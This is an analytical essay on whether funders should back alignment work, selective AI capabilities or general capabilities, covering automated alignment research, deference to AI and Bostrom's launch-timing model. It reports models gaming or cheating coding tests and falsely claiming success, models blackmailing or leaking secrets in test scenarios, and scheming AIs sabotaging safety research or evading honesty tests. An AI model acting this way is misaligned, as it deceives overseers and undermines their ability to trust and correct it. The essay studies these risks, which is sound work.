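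*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 using four safety benchmarks for AI agents. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behavior in records of what agents did, overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy on the harmless records had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Wang and colleagues treat their analyses as exploratory. The correlation between two of the benchmarks was −0.64 with seven models, an apparent tradeoff, but almost exactly zero with 18, so the −0.44 might shrink with more models too.

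More encouragingly, models that follow instructions better also tend to behave more safely on *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents plan long computer tasks. The trend is clearest for closed models, perhaps partly because of their safety training.

### What automated researchers have done so far

The best evidence that AI can do useful alignment work is Anthropic's study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten failures, including power seeking and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and earlier results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agent tried again.

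The score for a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For each failure, Chen and colleagues scored methods by the geometric mean of their improvements on three to five benchmarks. The score fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing just one. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each of the ten failures, the top-ranked method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

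For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. But the people got one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labor, rather than as a direct contest. In their view, people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

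A smaller experiment is closer to the plan of having one generation of models align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, the agent optimized its data against that same audit, which covers only those ten kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues also haven't tested whether such gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them.

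The study provides less evidence on whether a funder should pay for more capability. It mostly used one model as the researcher, so it can't show how fast alignment output rises as models improve. Running the same ten problems with several generations of model would measure that directly. The agents also cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If existing models can do this work so cheaply, a funder can buy more of it today with an alignment grant.

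Agents have done much worse at research without a score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is fairly close to alignment. The other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

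They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and both authors found some minor results interesting. But the agents dropped good hypotheses after small, weak tests. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Automated reviewers kept pointing out serious flaws, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again, as they needed to. Both runs ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

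Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the personas or data question with different software and a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

The main agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the task than the model. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a number to increase and hundreds of attempts, while the agents in the other study had to decide what would count as an answer. Much of the alignment research that matters for superintelligence is more like the second task, because nobody has a benchmark for whether a system far more capable than people would betray them.

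### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues think this difference could defeat automated alignment even if the AIs doing the research aren't scheming. A capabilities researcher can train a model, test it and try again, but an alignment researcher can't put a possibly dangerous system in a position to cause a disaster and see what happens. The evidence has to come from substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge what those imply about the real system. People are often bad at such judgments. In most sciences later experiments correct the mistakes, but in alignment the correction may come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

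AI agents that do alignment research could make errors harder to find. If developers train them on human approval, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people are least likely to notice. The agents may also share training data and even the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so many of them can make the same mistake. Suppose ten safety tests each have a one-in-ten chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, there is a one-in-ten-billion chance that all ten pass it. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all pass the model when it is false, the risk is at least 5%, and adding a thousand more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it.

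Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims success in 29% of cases. These are extreme tasks, and the figures don't show whether the problem is getting better or worse across models. But they show that models can be capable enough for serious research and still be unreliable about what they have done. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of it consisted of resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. They add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is only modest reassurance about a system that tries harder to hide its cheating.

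Automated alignment research can still be useful. Bowkis and colleagues want either to train agents on tasks that people can check and predict how well the skill carries over to tasks they can't, or to break hard judgments into parts that people can check. Making either approach work is an alignment problem that needs solving before people hand the research over to AI, and greater capability alone doesn't solve it.

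### Which research AI speeds up first

If AI speeds up both safety and capabilities research, it matters a great deal which speeds up first. In a 2026 forum post, a forecaster modeled which areas of research will first make ten years' progress in one year with AI's help. The model covers five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research, such as new training methods and better software for AI agents. Each area is scored from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI should speed it up sooner. The forecaster combined personal judgments with ratings from several AI models, then took a weighted average.

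Research is easier to automate if it consists of short tasks, needs engineering more than new insight, has plenty of published work to learn from, and gives clear feedback on success. Extra AI labor helps more where computing power isn't the main constraint. A scheming AI would be more likely to sabotage safety research than capabilities research. Companies will put more effort into automating whatever earns them money. The table shows the average scores over the five areas on each side, and the last column gives each factor's contribution to the final gap.

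| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Routine work more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Labor matters more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
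| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** | **+1.24** |

Capabilities research scores higher overall, although the two groups overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93 and methods for controlling untrusted AI score 5.78, both above new algorithms for the main stage of training, at 5.37. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on insight and hardly anyone can tell when it is making progress.

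The scores are guesses, and the result depends on the weights. If AI labor became very cheap while chips stayed scarce, it would be reasonable to double the weight on computing power, which would cut capabilities research's lead to about 0.14. Removing the scheming factor would still leave capabilities research ahead by more than 0.9.

One critic of the model expects task length to favor safety much more than the table suggests. Once an AI system can handle week-long tasks, capabilities researchers need week-long tests to tell whether a change has improved it. Safety researchers already rely on shorter substitutes, because they could never run their natural test, which is to give a system enough power to take over and see whether it does. The critic accepts that some capabilities research would avoid this delay, such as making a fixed model cheaper to run. Chen and colleagues worry instead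 that the harder alignment failures will appear only during days of agent work, so each experiment will take longer and alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Who is right depends on whether short tests can reveal the failures that matter, and the benchmark studies so far give little reason for confidence that they can.

Feedback is also the factor funders can influence most. If safety research had feedback as clear as capabilities research, its average in the model would rise from 5.21 to 6.39, almost closing the gap. Better general models wouldn't automatically supply that feedback, so someone would have to build tests that track real alignment closely enough for AI researchers to optimize against them without learning to fool the tests.

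## The case for advancing only selected capabilities

If general progress doesn't lengthen the period between helpful AI and dangerous AI, a funder can try to lengthen it by paying only for the skills that help. This approach, a form of differential development within AI, falls between funding alignment and funding general capabilities. Its supporters accept that making models better at everything also brings dangerous AI sooner. But they think some skills advance work on alignment and other serious problems much more than they advance dangerous AI, and that companies will be slow to develop those skills unless somebody else pays.

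### Tools for judgment, coordination and particular risks

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, lists promising applications in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Some of the tools would improve judgment. A forecasting system with a good record could warn a government about a dangerous ability before it arrives, and could give rival countries the same expectations about it. Other tools would help with coordination, for example by searching for agreements that AI companies would prefer to a race, or by inspecting weapons sites without leaking secrets. The rest deal with particular risks, and include automated alignment research, better information security and systems that stop people from synthesizing pandemic viruses.

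Forethought favors these tools because each helps with a necessary step in handling a danger: noticing it, agreeing on a response or carrying out the response. It guesses that less direct routes deserve lower priority, such as improving crop yields, which might prevent a famine that could lead to a war and then a catastrophe. It also warns that a small group could use coordination tools to take power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats.

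A funder could speed up the development of these tools in several ways. One is to collect training data, such as records of past mistakes for a system that warns decision-makers, or researchers' working notes for a system that automates their field. Another is to build tests that developers can train against, such as a good benchmark for negotiation. A funder could also pay for software around an existing model. The next model may make that software obsolete, but it could still be worth building if it helps at a critical time. As AI does more research, persuading companies and governments to devote computing power to these uses will also matter more. Sometimes the obstacle is a bad interface or an institution that isn't ready to use the tool, rather than the AI itself.

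Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. It expects a speedup of a few weeks or months for obviously profitable tools, and perhaps many months or years for tools that companies neglect. Even this gain may disappear if a funder builds something that a company would have built anyway, because the company can then put its money elsewhere and the tool ends up no further ahead. The best targets are therefore tools that earn little, and work that AI can't soon reproduce cheaply, such as slow biological experiments.

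A few months can still matter if they change the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose AI that can design a pandemic virus arrives in month 30, and a screening system that would stop people from making the virus arrives in month 32. Bringing only the screening system forward by three months would close the gap, but bringing both forward by three months would still leave the world exposed for two months. As with the two years in Soares's model, a small shift reverses the order only if the two dates were already close. If the screening system were going to be five years late, bringing it forward by three months would shorten the exposure only slightly.

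Based on this argument, Forethought suggests that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools. This figure is a judgment, not a calculation. Forethought also points out that a single group can speed up a useful tool without anyone's permission, whereas slowing down a dangerous one often requires wide agreement.

The same tools could accelerate AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that a negotiation tool would probably have very little net effect on the pace of AI, since it is far from the core of AI research. It might create excitement that attracts investment, but it also draws talented people away from other AI work. Automating research in one field could help to automate it in others, and Forethought accepts that this acceleration is a drawback to weigh against earlier access to the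 tool. The case for advancing selected capabilities is therefore easier to make for treaty verification than for automated alignment research, the tool that would do most for alignment.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes turning this distinction into policy. It treats AI research and development as the most worrying ability, because progress could become extremely fast once AI can fully automate it. Under the proposal, only an international project would be allowed to do very large training runs aimed at automating that work or at producing technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could build other kinds of advanced AI, and governments would encourage the most helpful kinds with grants, prizes and promises to buy them. Forethought hopes that before anyone has a dangerous general system, there will be systems that are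 superhuman at forecasting or at finding good treaties, just as chess programs are superhuman only at chess. It describes the proposal as work in progress and acknowledges that somebody might retrain a permitted model to do what the rules prohibit.

### Handing safety work to AI early

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny give a more specific reason to improve selected skills in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). They observe that as AI improves, people can usefully check less and less of its work. At some point a company may have to defer to AI systems, letting them do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, handling outside threats and choosing a strategy. Greenblatt and Stastny think doing this in a rush would be hugely risky and would much prefer more time. But if the company can't get more time, it has to decide how capable the AI should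 be when it is given this work.

Proponents of advancing only selected capabilities argue that an AI should be only slightly more capable than its work requires. They expect more capable systems to be more likely to scheme, and harder to catch if they do. People can also oversee a weaker system better on any given task, which makes it easier to train the system to do what they want. And a weaker model does less damage if somebody steals it or uses it to seize power.

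A stronger AI would get more done, but Greenblatt and Stastny reply that systems only as capable as the best human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people. Since people would need months to make the handover safe, they think it matters little whether the AI then works 20 times or 500 times as fast. This depends on how much work the AI has to do. At 20 times human speed, two years of human work takes about five weeks, which is short next to months of preparation, but twenty years of work takes a whole year. In that case the first AI might have to build a faster successor, a decision Greenblatt and Stastny would leave to it.

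The first AI doesn't have to be perfect, because each generation would help to align the next. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this can happen, but unsure how good the first AI has to be. They think that, given a good start, the AIs would have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead. The estimate doesn't include the chance of getting that good start, which is the hardest part.

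This role would require the AI to do confusing conceptual research, anticipate safety problems and make strategic decisions whose results can't be observed in time to learn from, so excellent programming wouldn't be enough. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest aiming for roughly the level of top human experts. They think the judgment of any of several well-known researchers, including Soares and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, would probably be good enough, although they disagree strongly with one another. Worse judgment within that range might make the work five times slower, but Greenblatt and Stastny expect the AIs to have enough labor to test several approaches and correct many of their errors.

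Greenblatt and Stastny worry that conceptual skills will arrive late because companies have weak reasons to develop them. A company quickly notices if its model writes broken code, but it may never notice that the model gives poor advice about the long-term future. It could concentrate on tasks that are easy to check and hope the skills carry over to other work. AI might then become far more capable than safety work requires before it is any good at safety work. A company could even have a reason to avoid good judgment in a model, since an honest model with good judgment might tell the staff their employer is being reckless. But customers also want help with work that is hard to check, and methods developed for them might work for safety too. Greenblatt and Stastny don't estimate how likely that is.

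### What better conceptual reasoning would change

A 2026 forum post presents this argument as a diagram with rough numbers. In its scenario, a responsible company has three months before a rival's AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Preparing for this might take people 25 to 125 years of conceptual work, so the company needs AI to do that work 100 to 500 times faster. If people have to check everything, the speedup might be only tenfold, even with good tools. The post therefore argues that the company should let the AI work mostly unchecked.

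AI might think 50 times as fast as people, and working around the clock would multiply that by three. Having 100,000 AI workers instead of 1,000 people might multiply the speedup by another ten to twenty. Together these would make it at least 1,500, well over 500, but extra workers don't help with research that has to happen in sequence. Without them the speedup is 150, so one of Soares's 25-year pieces would take two months even if the AI never had to wait for an experiment, which only just fits into the three months.

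Suppose a funder pays for training that improves conceptual reasoning and leaves the model's general level almost unchanged. The result depends on the company. In a hypothetical case, the work requires a conceptual score of 100. Without special training, conceptual reasoning and the abilities that would make a scheming AI dangerous both rise by one point for every point of general capability. The training adds 10 points to conceptual reasoning, but it also adds 4 points to the dangerous abilities.

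| What the company does | General capability | Conceptual reasoning | Dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over without the special training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adds the training and hands over earlier | 90 | 100 | 94 |
| Adds the training and still waits for 100 | 100 | 110 | 104 |

In the second row, the AI is just as good at conceptual work but less dangerous. The company also reaches that level sooner, which leaves it more time for testing. In the third row, the AI does better work after the handover, but it is more dangerous than if the funder had done nothing.

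More generally, let b be the boost to conceptual reasoning and τ the share of it that spills over into dangerous abilities. Dangerous abilities change by (τ − 1)b if the company hands over earlier and by τb if it doesn't. An early handover is safer whenever τ is below one, so supporters can accept that the training has some dangerous side effects, but their case depends on the company stopping early. The calculation also leaves out any harm from rivals copying the training.

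The diagram's author lists several conditions under which the argument fails or becomes weaker:

- The company races ahead as fast as it can, or hands over on a fixed date whatever its AI can do. The special training then makes the AI more dangerous at the time of the handover.
- No company ever hands over. People checking the AI's work remain the limit on how much gets done, so better conceptual reasoning adds some danger and little useful work.
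- Larger models turn out to be less inclined to scheme, perhaps because they learn from fewer and better training tasks. Stopping early is then not the safer choice.
- Something else could still have prevented the catastrophe, such as government action or a rival's failure. An early handover to a scheming AI throws that chance away.
- Company leaders or a government use the same strategic skills to seize power. Oversight is little protection against this, because the people in charge can switch it off.

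The author also worries that the approach relies on too many uncertain claims. If an argument needed five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The author still thinks the argument is broadly correct, but suggests that simple rules, such as avoiding actions that directly cause catastrophic harm, might be a better guide.

### What a grant for conceptual reasoning would buy

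The Conceptual Reasoning Index is part of an attempt to put this idea into practice. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the index's main dataset contains 560 texts that take a position on a question in fields such as decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, along with 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings correlate with theirs. The premise is that people who disagree about the nature of morality can still agree that a particular argument about it is bad.

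The experts gave 2,140 ratings and rated every argument at least once, so at least 782 arguments, more than half of the dataset, have only one rating. For these, the "right" answer is one person's opinion. That may be good enough for comparing models, but it is more worrying if developers train against such ratings, because a model could learn to imitate the experts' taste, including their mistakes. Greenblatt and Stastny discuss this problem for conceptual work generally, and suggest training models with deliberately worse judges and checking how much the models' performance drops on harder questions. Alignment research also requires thinking of good arguments, which is a different skill from judging them.

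The same team has sought donations on Manifund, a website for funding projects, to improve AI models' conceptual reasoning through elicitation and fine-tuning. Elicitation means getting a model to use abilities it already has, for example with a better prompt, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. The team is motivated partly by alignment, but it also wants AI to help with the theory of how agents might cooperate without communicating, by reasoning about one another's decisions.

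The people doing this work admit that it is hard to be selective. On the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* concedes that many of the relevant skills, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, are the ones that cause AI risk and that companies already develop. The team hopes to pick out improvements that are good on balance. When the index came out in August 2026, Cooper wrote that the team planned to publish a proper argument for this kind of work later. The index provides some evidence against the claim of neglect. The best model scored about four-fifths of the practical ceiling, which suggests that ordinary progress has already produced a good deal of the skill, at least where it consists of judging arguments.

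### Better strategy as a route to a pause

Another proposal from the LessWrong forum is to improve AI's strategic competence. An AI that reasons well about strategy might realize that it is too dangerous for AI systems to redesign themselves before anyone knows how to align the result. It could then advise people to pause and help them arrange the pause. Its proponent had previously hoped to make AI good enough at philosophy to align the next generation, but now thinks this may be too hard. Like philosophy, strategy gives researchers little feedback, but its goals are clearer, and AI can build on skill at smaller strategic problems, which are easier to train on.

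The author warns that all this requires AI of roughly human ability to be aligned already. If it isn't, better strategy would make it easier for the AI to take over. That would be a spillover close to one in the table above.

Commenters also object that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate everyone else. An AI that agrees with them may not change much, especially if companies train their models to be less alarming. One commenter expects strategic skill to come with general progress anyway, and thinks it will be harder to give rival governments good reason to trust the advice of one another's AI systems. If so, funding ways to check AI advice, or Forethought's treaty tools, would do more good than funding better strategic thinking.

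### Skills that alignment and AI research share

The most direct reply to the middle view, also a 2026 LessWrong post, begins by listing what makes today's models bad at alignment research. They reason badly about messy questions, are poorly calibrated and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. These weaknesses also make them bad at AI research. A company choosing which of many ideas deserves an expensive training run needs good judgment without quick feedback, as an alignment researcher does. A grant that removes this weakness may therefore speed up both kinds of research.

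The critic also doubts that gains stay within the capabilities a funder wants to advance. Chain-of-thought prompting looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it worked on many kinds of problems and helped inspire the reasoning models that companies now sell. Training on logic puzzles has likewise improved results on unrelated mathematics tests. These examples show that a narrow improvement can spread, but not how often it does, since researchers are more likely to notice and report techniques that worked widely. Ren and colleagues' study of safety benchmarks found that a single combination of test scores explained most of the differences between models. That also fits the critic's view, but the models differed in size and training, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone trains a single skill.

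Any acceleration leaves less time for projects that better AI can't easily speed up. The critic mentions campaigning for a pause, raising money for new alignment methods and developing ways to verify how countries use their chips. Better AI could help with campaigning, but companies would have the best models and could use them to campaign against a pause.

Greenblatt and Stastny accept some of this. They write that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable" and care mainly about whether helpful AI gains time relative to dangerous AI. They also don't recommend making AI more useful in general, which they think would clearly accelerate AI and be a poor use of effort in most circumstances. Their reply works if conceptual training brings forward the arrival of helpful AI much more than that of dangerous AI, but they don't show that it does.

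There is also a tension in how some supporters defend the work. They say that conceptual reasoning is neglected and easy to improve, but also that a small group can't noticeably advance general AI because companies have already found the easy gains. As the critic points out, these claims fit together only if the two kinds of skill overlap very little. (Whether a small group can move the frontier at all is a separate question.)

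The critic's other main objection is that a company couldn't safely defer to an AI, even one brilliant at alignment research, while models still flatter their users and misreport their work. The critic expects conceptual skill to arrive anyway as models grow or as companies train for research taste, but sees no similar reason to expect models to become trustworthy. If so, direct alignment work would do as much for a safe handover as conceptual training, while accelerating AI progress less.

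Which of the two is the limit depends partly on how AI research is likely to go wrong. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* starts from the possibility that the main danger is slop, meaning work that looks good but isn't, from AI that has no hidden plan. In that case, better AI reasoning would help with alignment directly, but if the main danger is scheming, it could make things worse. Greenblatt and Stastny think the main danger depends on the developer. On the current path, they expect somewhat more of the risk to come from AIs that lack judgment, competence or sufficient alignment than from schemers. For a careful developer with months of lead time, they think most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. This is a problem for the middle view, because the diagram's argument depends on a careful developer, for whom trust is the bigger problem.

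Supporters can answer that companies already have a reason to fix much of the bad behavior the critic mentions. Customers dislike a model that lies about finishing a job, and Greenblatt and Stastny expect companies to get AI to follow instructions on short, easily checked tasks. But companies have much less reason to look for a scheming AI that behaves well in every test. Funding work on that problem avoids the objection about neglect and most of the objection about acceleration.

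### An experiment that could decide it

The critic argues that conceptual training takes unnecessary risks when other options look as good, but doesn't claim to know that it is harmful. The critic would change their mind if shown examples of language models that improved at one skill without a more general method behind the gain. Greenblatt and Stastny propose experiments to find out which kinds of training carry over to the skills they care about, so both sides should be interested in the same test.

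Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one on conceptual reasoning and give the other the same amount of ordinary training. They would then compare both copies on alignment tasks, AI research tasks and unrelated tasks. Months of ordinary progress would be a better unit for the gains than raw scores, because ten points on one test may mean much less than ten points on another. The researchers could estimate how many months of progress each gain represents by running earlier models on the same tasks.

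Suppose conceptual training is worth six months of progress on alignment tasks and one month on AI research tasks. If these gains translate directly into dates, helpful AI comes six months earlier and dangerous AI one month earlier. Under the earlier condition, k(s − d) > d, the training increases the total amount of alignment work if AI contributes more than a fifth as much as people do. If the gain on AI research tasks is five months instead, AI has to contribute more than five times as much as people. The same six-month gain on alignment tasks could therefore justify the grant or count against it, depending on the size of the gain on AI research tasks.

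The alignment tasks would be the hardest part to design, since a model may have read the published answers. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest using unpublished research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has some, and researchers could check whether a model rediscovers or improves on the results. Researchers would also have to test the model for honesty and flattery before and after the training. If it became a better researcher but no more honest, that would support the critic's view that trust is the limit. But such tests would provide little evidence about scheming, because a scheming model would try to pass them.

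A second stage would test whether techniques spread to other capabilities. One team could give its training method to another team, which would try to use it to make a model better at AI research. If researchers had tried chain-of-thought prompting only on philosophy, it might have looked selective in the first stage, and the second stage would have shown that it was not. This stage might advance AI research, so the teams would have to decide beforehand what to publish.

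Funders could reasonably disagree about how to judge the results on the unrelated tasks. If the conceptually trained model also became much better at chemistry or law, the training wasn't selective, and some of the new skills might be dangerous. But a funder who also cares about disease and poverty would count many of those gains in the grant's favor.

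## The case that benefits outside alignment decide the matter

A funder who counts gains in medicine and science as well as in alignment might consider general capabilities work the better grant even if it does little for alignment and brings dangerous AI closer, because people are dying now of things that more capable AI could prevent. Bostrom (2026), who spent much of his career warning about existential risk, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, mostly from aging and disease. An aligned superintelligence might find treatments for nearly all of these causes, including therapies that restore old people to youthful health. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics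 often do.

He adopts the person-affecting view throughout, so only people alive today count, and he doesn't claim this is the whole of ethics. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. The paper is about when to launch a superintelligence and doesn't discuss grants, but general capabilities work affects the launch date whenever it accelerates AI. If an earlier launch is better, then h, the harm from acceleration in the original inequality, is negative.

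### Launching now or never

Bostrom first assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. (Global life expectancy is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) With superintelligence, he assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises average remaining life as long as

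(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the thresholds rise to 98.6% and 67%.

The 97% figure depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year now. If people discount future years at 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. The threshold then falls to 44%.

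Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of people who die. One critic points out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then do exactly as well in this model as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would accept the first launch, but it would leave some 250 million people alive, so anyone who cares whether humanity survives will think the second is far worse.

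The model also treats death as the worst possible result. If a misaligned AI might do something worse to people than kill them, the thresholds are too high. Bostrom thinks such an AI could also leave many people alive, in which case the thresholds are too low.

These thresholds apply to a choice between launching today and never launching, but a funder who can speed up AI slightly needs to know whether a launch next year is better than a launch the year after.

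### How long to wait

Let m be the share of people who die each year and P the risk of AI catastrophe at launch, which falls as alignment work makes progress. After t years, a fraction e^(−mt) of the people alive today are still alive, and they survive the launch with probability 1 − P. Someone alive today therefore has a chance of e^(−mt)(1 − P) of getting the long life. That chance rises with further waiting as long as

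yearly fall in P > m(1 − P)

The left side is the gain from another year of alignment work, and the right side is the share of people who die during that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would have saved them, which is the loss from waiting.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. With P at 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts P by more than 0.76% × 0.8, or about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom instead assumes that 1 in 40 people (2.5%) die each year, so the year would have to cut P by more than 2 percentage points.

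The figures differ because people's chance of dying rises steeply with age. A constant annual death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years. A constant rate of 0.76% gives the right number of deaths next year and is much more accurate than 2.5% for a delay of a few years. It is too low for a long delay, because it implies that people will live another 130 years on average.

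This choice has a large effect on Bostrom's results. His formula for the best waiting time also counts the years people live while they wait:

t = (1/r) × ln[P₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

P₀ is the risk today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% gives a wait of eight months, while a death rate of 0.76% gives about eleven years. The death rate of people alive today would rise over those years, but even a rate of 1% gives a wait of more than eight years. Much of the apparent urgency therefore comes from treating a young population as if it were dying at a steady 2.5% a year.

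The waiting rule also lets a funder compare speed with safety. With P at 20%, launching a month earlier saves as many people in expectation as cutting P by 0.05 points. Cutting P by a full point, with the launch date unchanged, would save about 82 million people in expectation, the same as launching more than a year and a half earlier. The person-affecting view therefore gives a strong reason to fund alignment too, because nobody gets the cures unless the launch succeeds. (How much speed or safety one grant can buy is a separate question.)

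Both very fast and very slow alignment progress favor an early launch. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes so small that waiting another year can't reduce it much further. If progress is slow, waiting another year never reduces the risk much, and people keep dying in the meantime. Rates of progress between these extremes favor the longest waits. The table shows the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the risk starts at 50%.

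| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
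| 99% | 12 months | 12 months | 11 months |

Discounting favors waiting because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries, while the risk of dying at launch is still near. But if life afterward would be much better, discounting can favor launching sooner, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Bostrom says changes like these don't overturn his basic result. That holds when alignment progresses quickly, but in the first three rows the best policy switches between launching now and waiting for decades or forever.

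He also considers people who value each additional year of life less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. If people are as cautious as studies of how they value length of life suggest, the wait in the table rises from 6.7 years to 8.4 years. Launching after that wait would still carry a 21% risk of killing everyone.

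### Moving fast, then pausing

Alignment probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once a system is ready to launch, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress then. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before the system is ready. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months and 25% for the next year. The rate returns to 5% or 10% for five years and drops to 2% after that.

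If this is right, waiting does the most good just after the system is ready, and Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the risk is 20% today, it falls by 5% a year, and a system will be ready in five years. If people could choose both when the system is ready and when to launch it, the best plan would be to have it ready immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. But if the risk is 80% today, they should take the whole five years to get it ready and then pause for another 2.2 years.

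A simpler calculation shows how much of the benefit comes from the pause. It uses Bostrom's rates of alignment progress for the 20% case, but today's death rate of 0.76%. The table gives the share of people alive today who can expect to survive both the wait and the launch.

| System ready | Launch without a pause | Launch after a 1.3-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| In five years | 81.4% | 87.6% |

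Having the system five years sooner saves about 1% of the people alive today if there is a pause, but loses slightly more than that if there isn't. The pause itself saves between 6% and 9%, so it matters much more than how soon the system is ready. Bostrom also thinks a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than a small change in the date when the system is ready.

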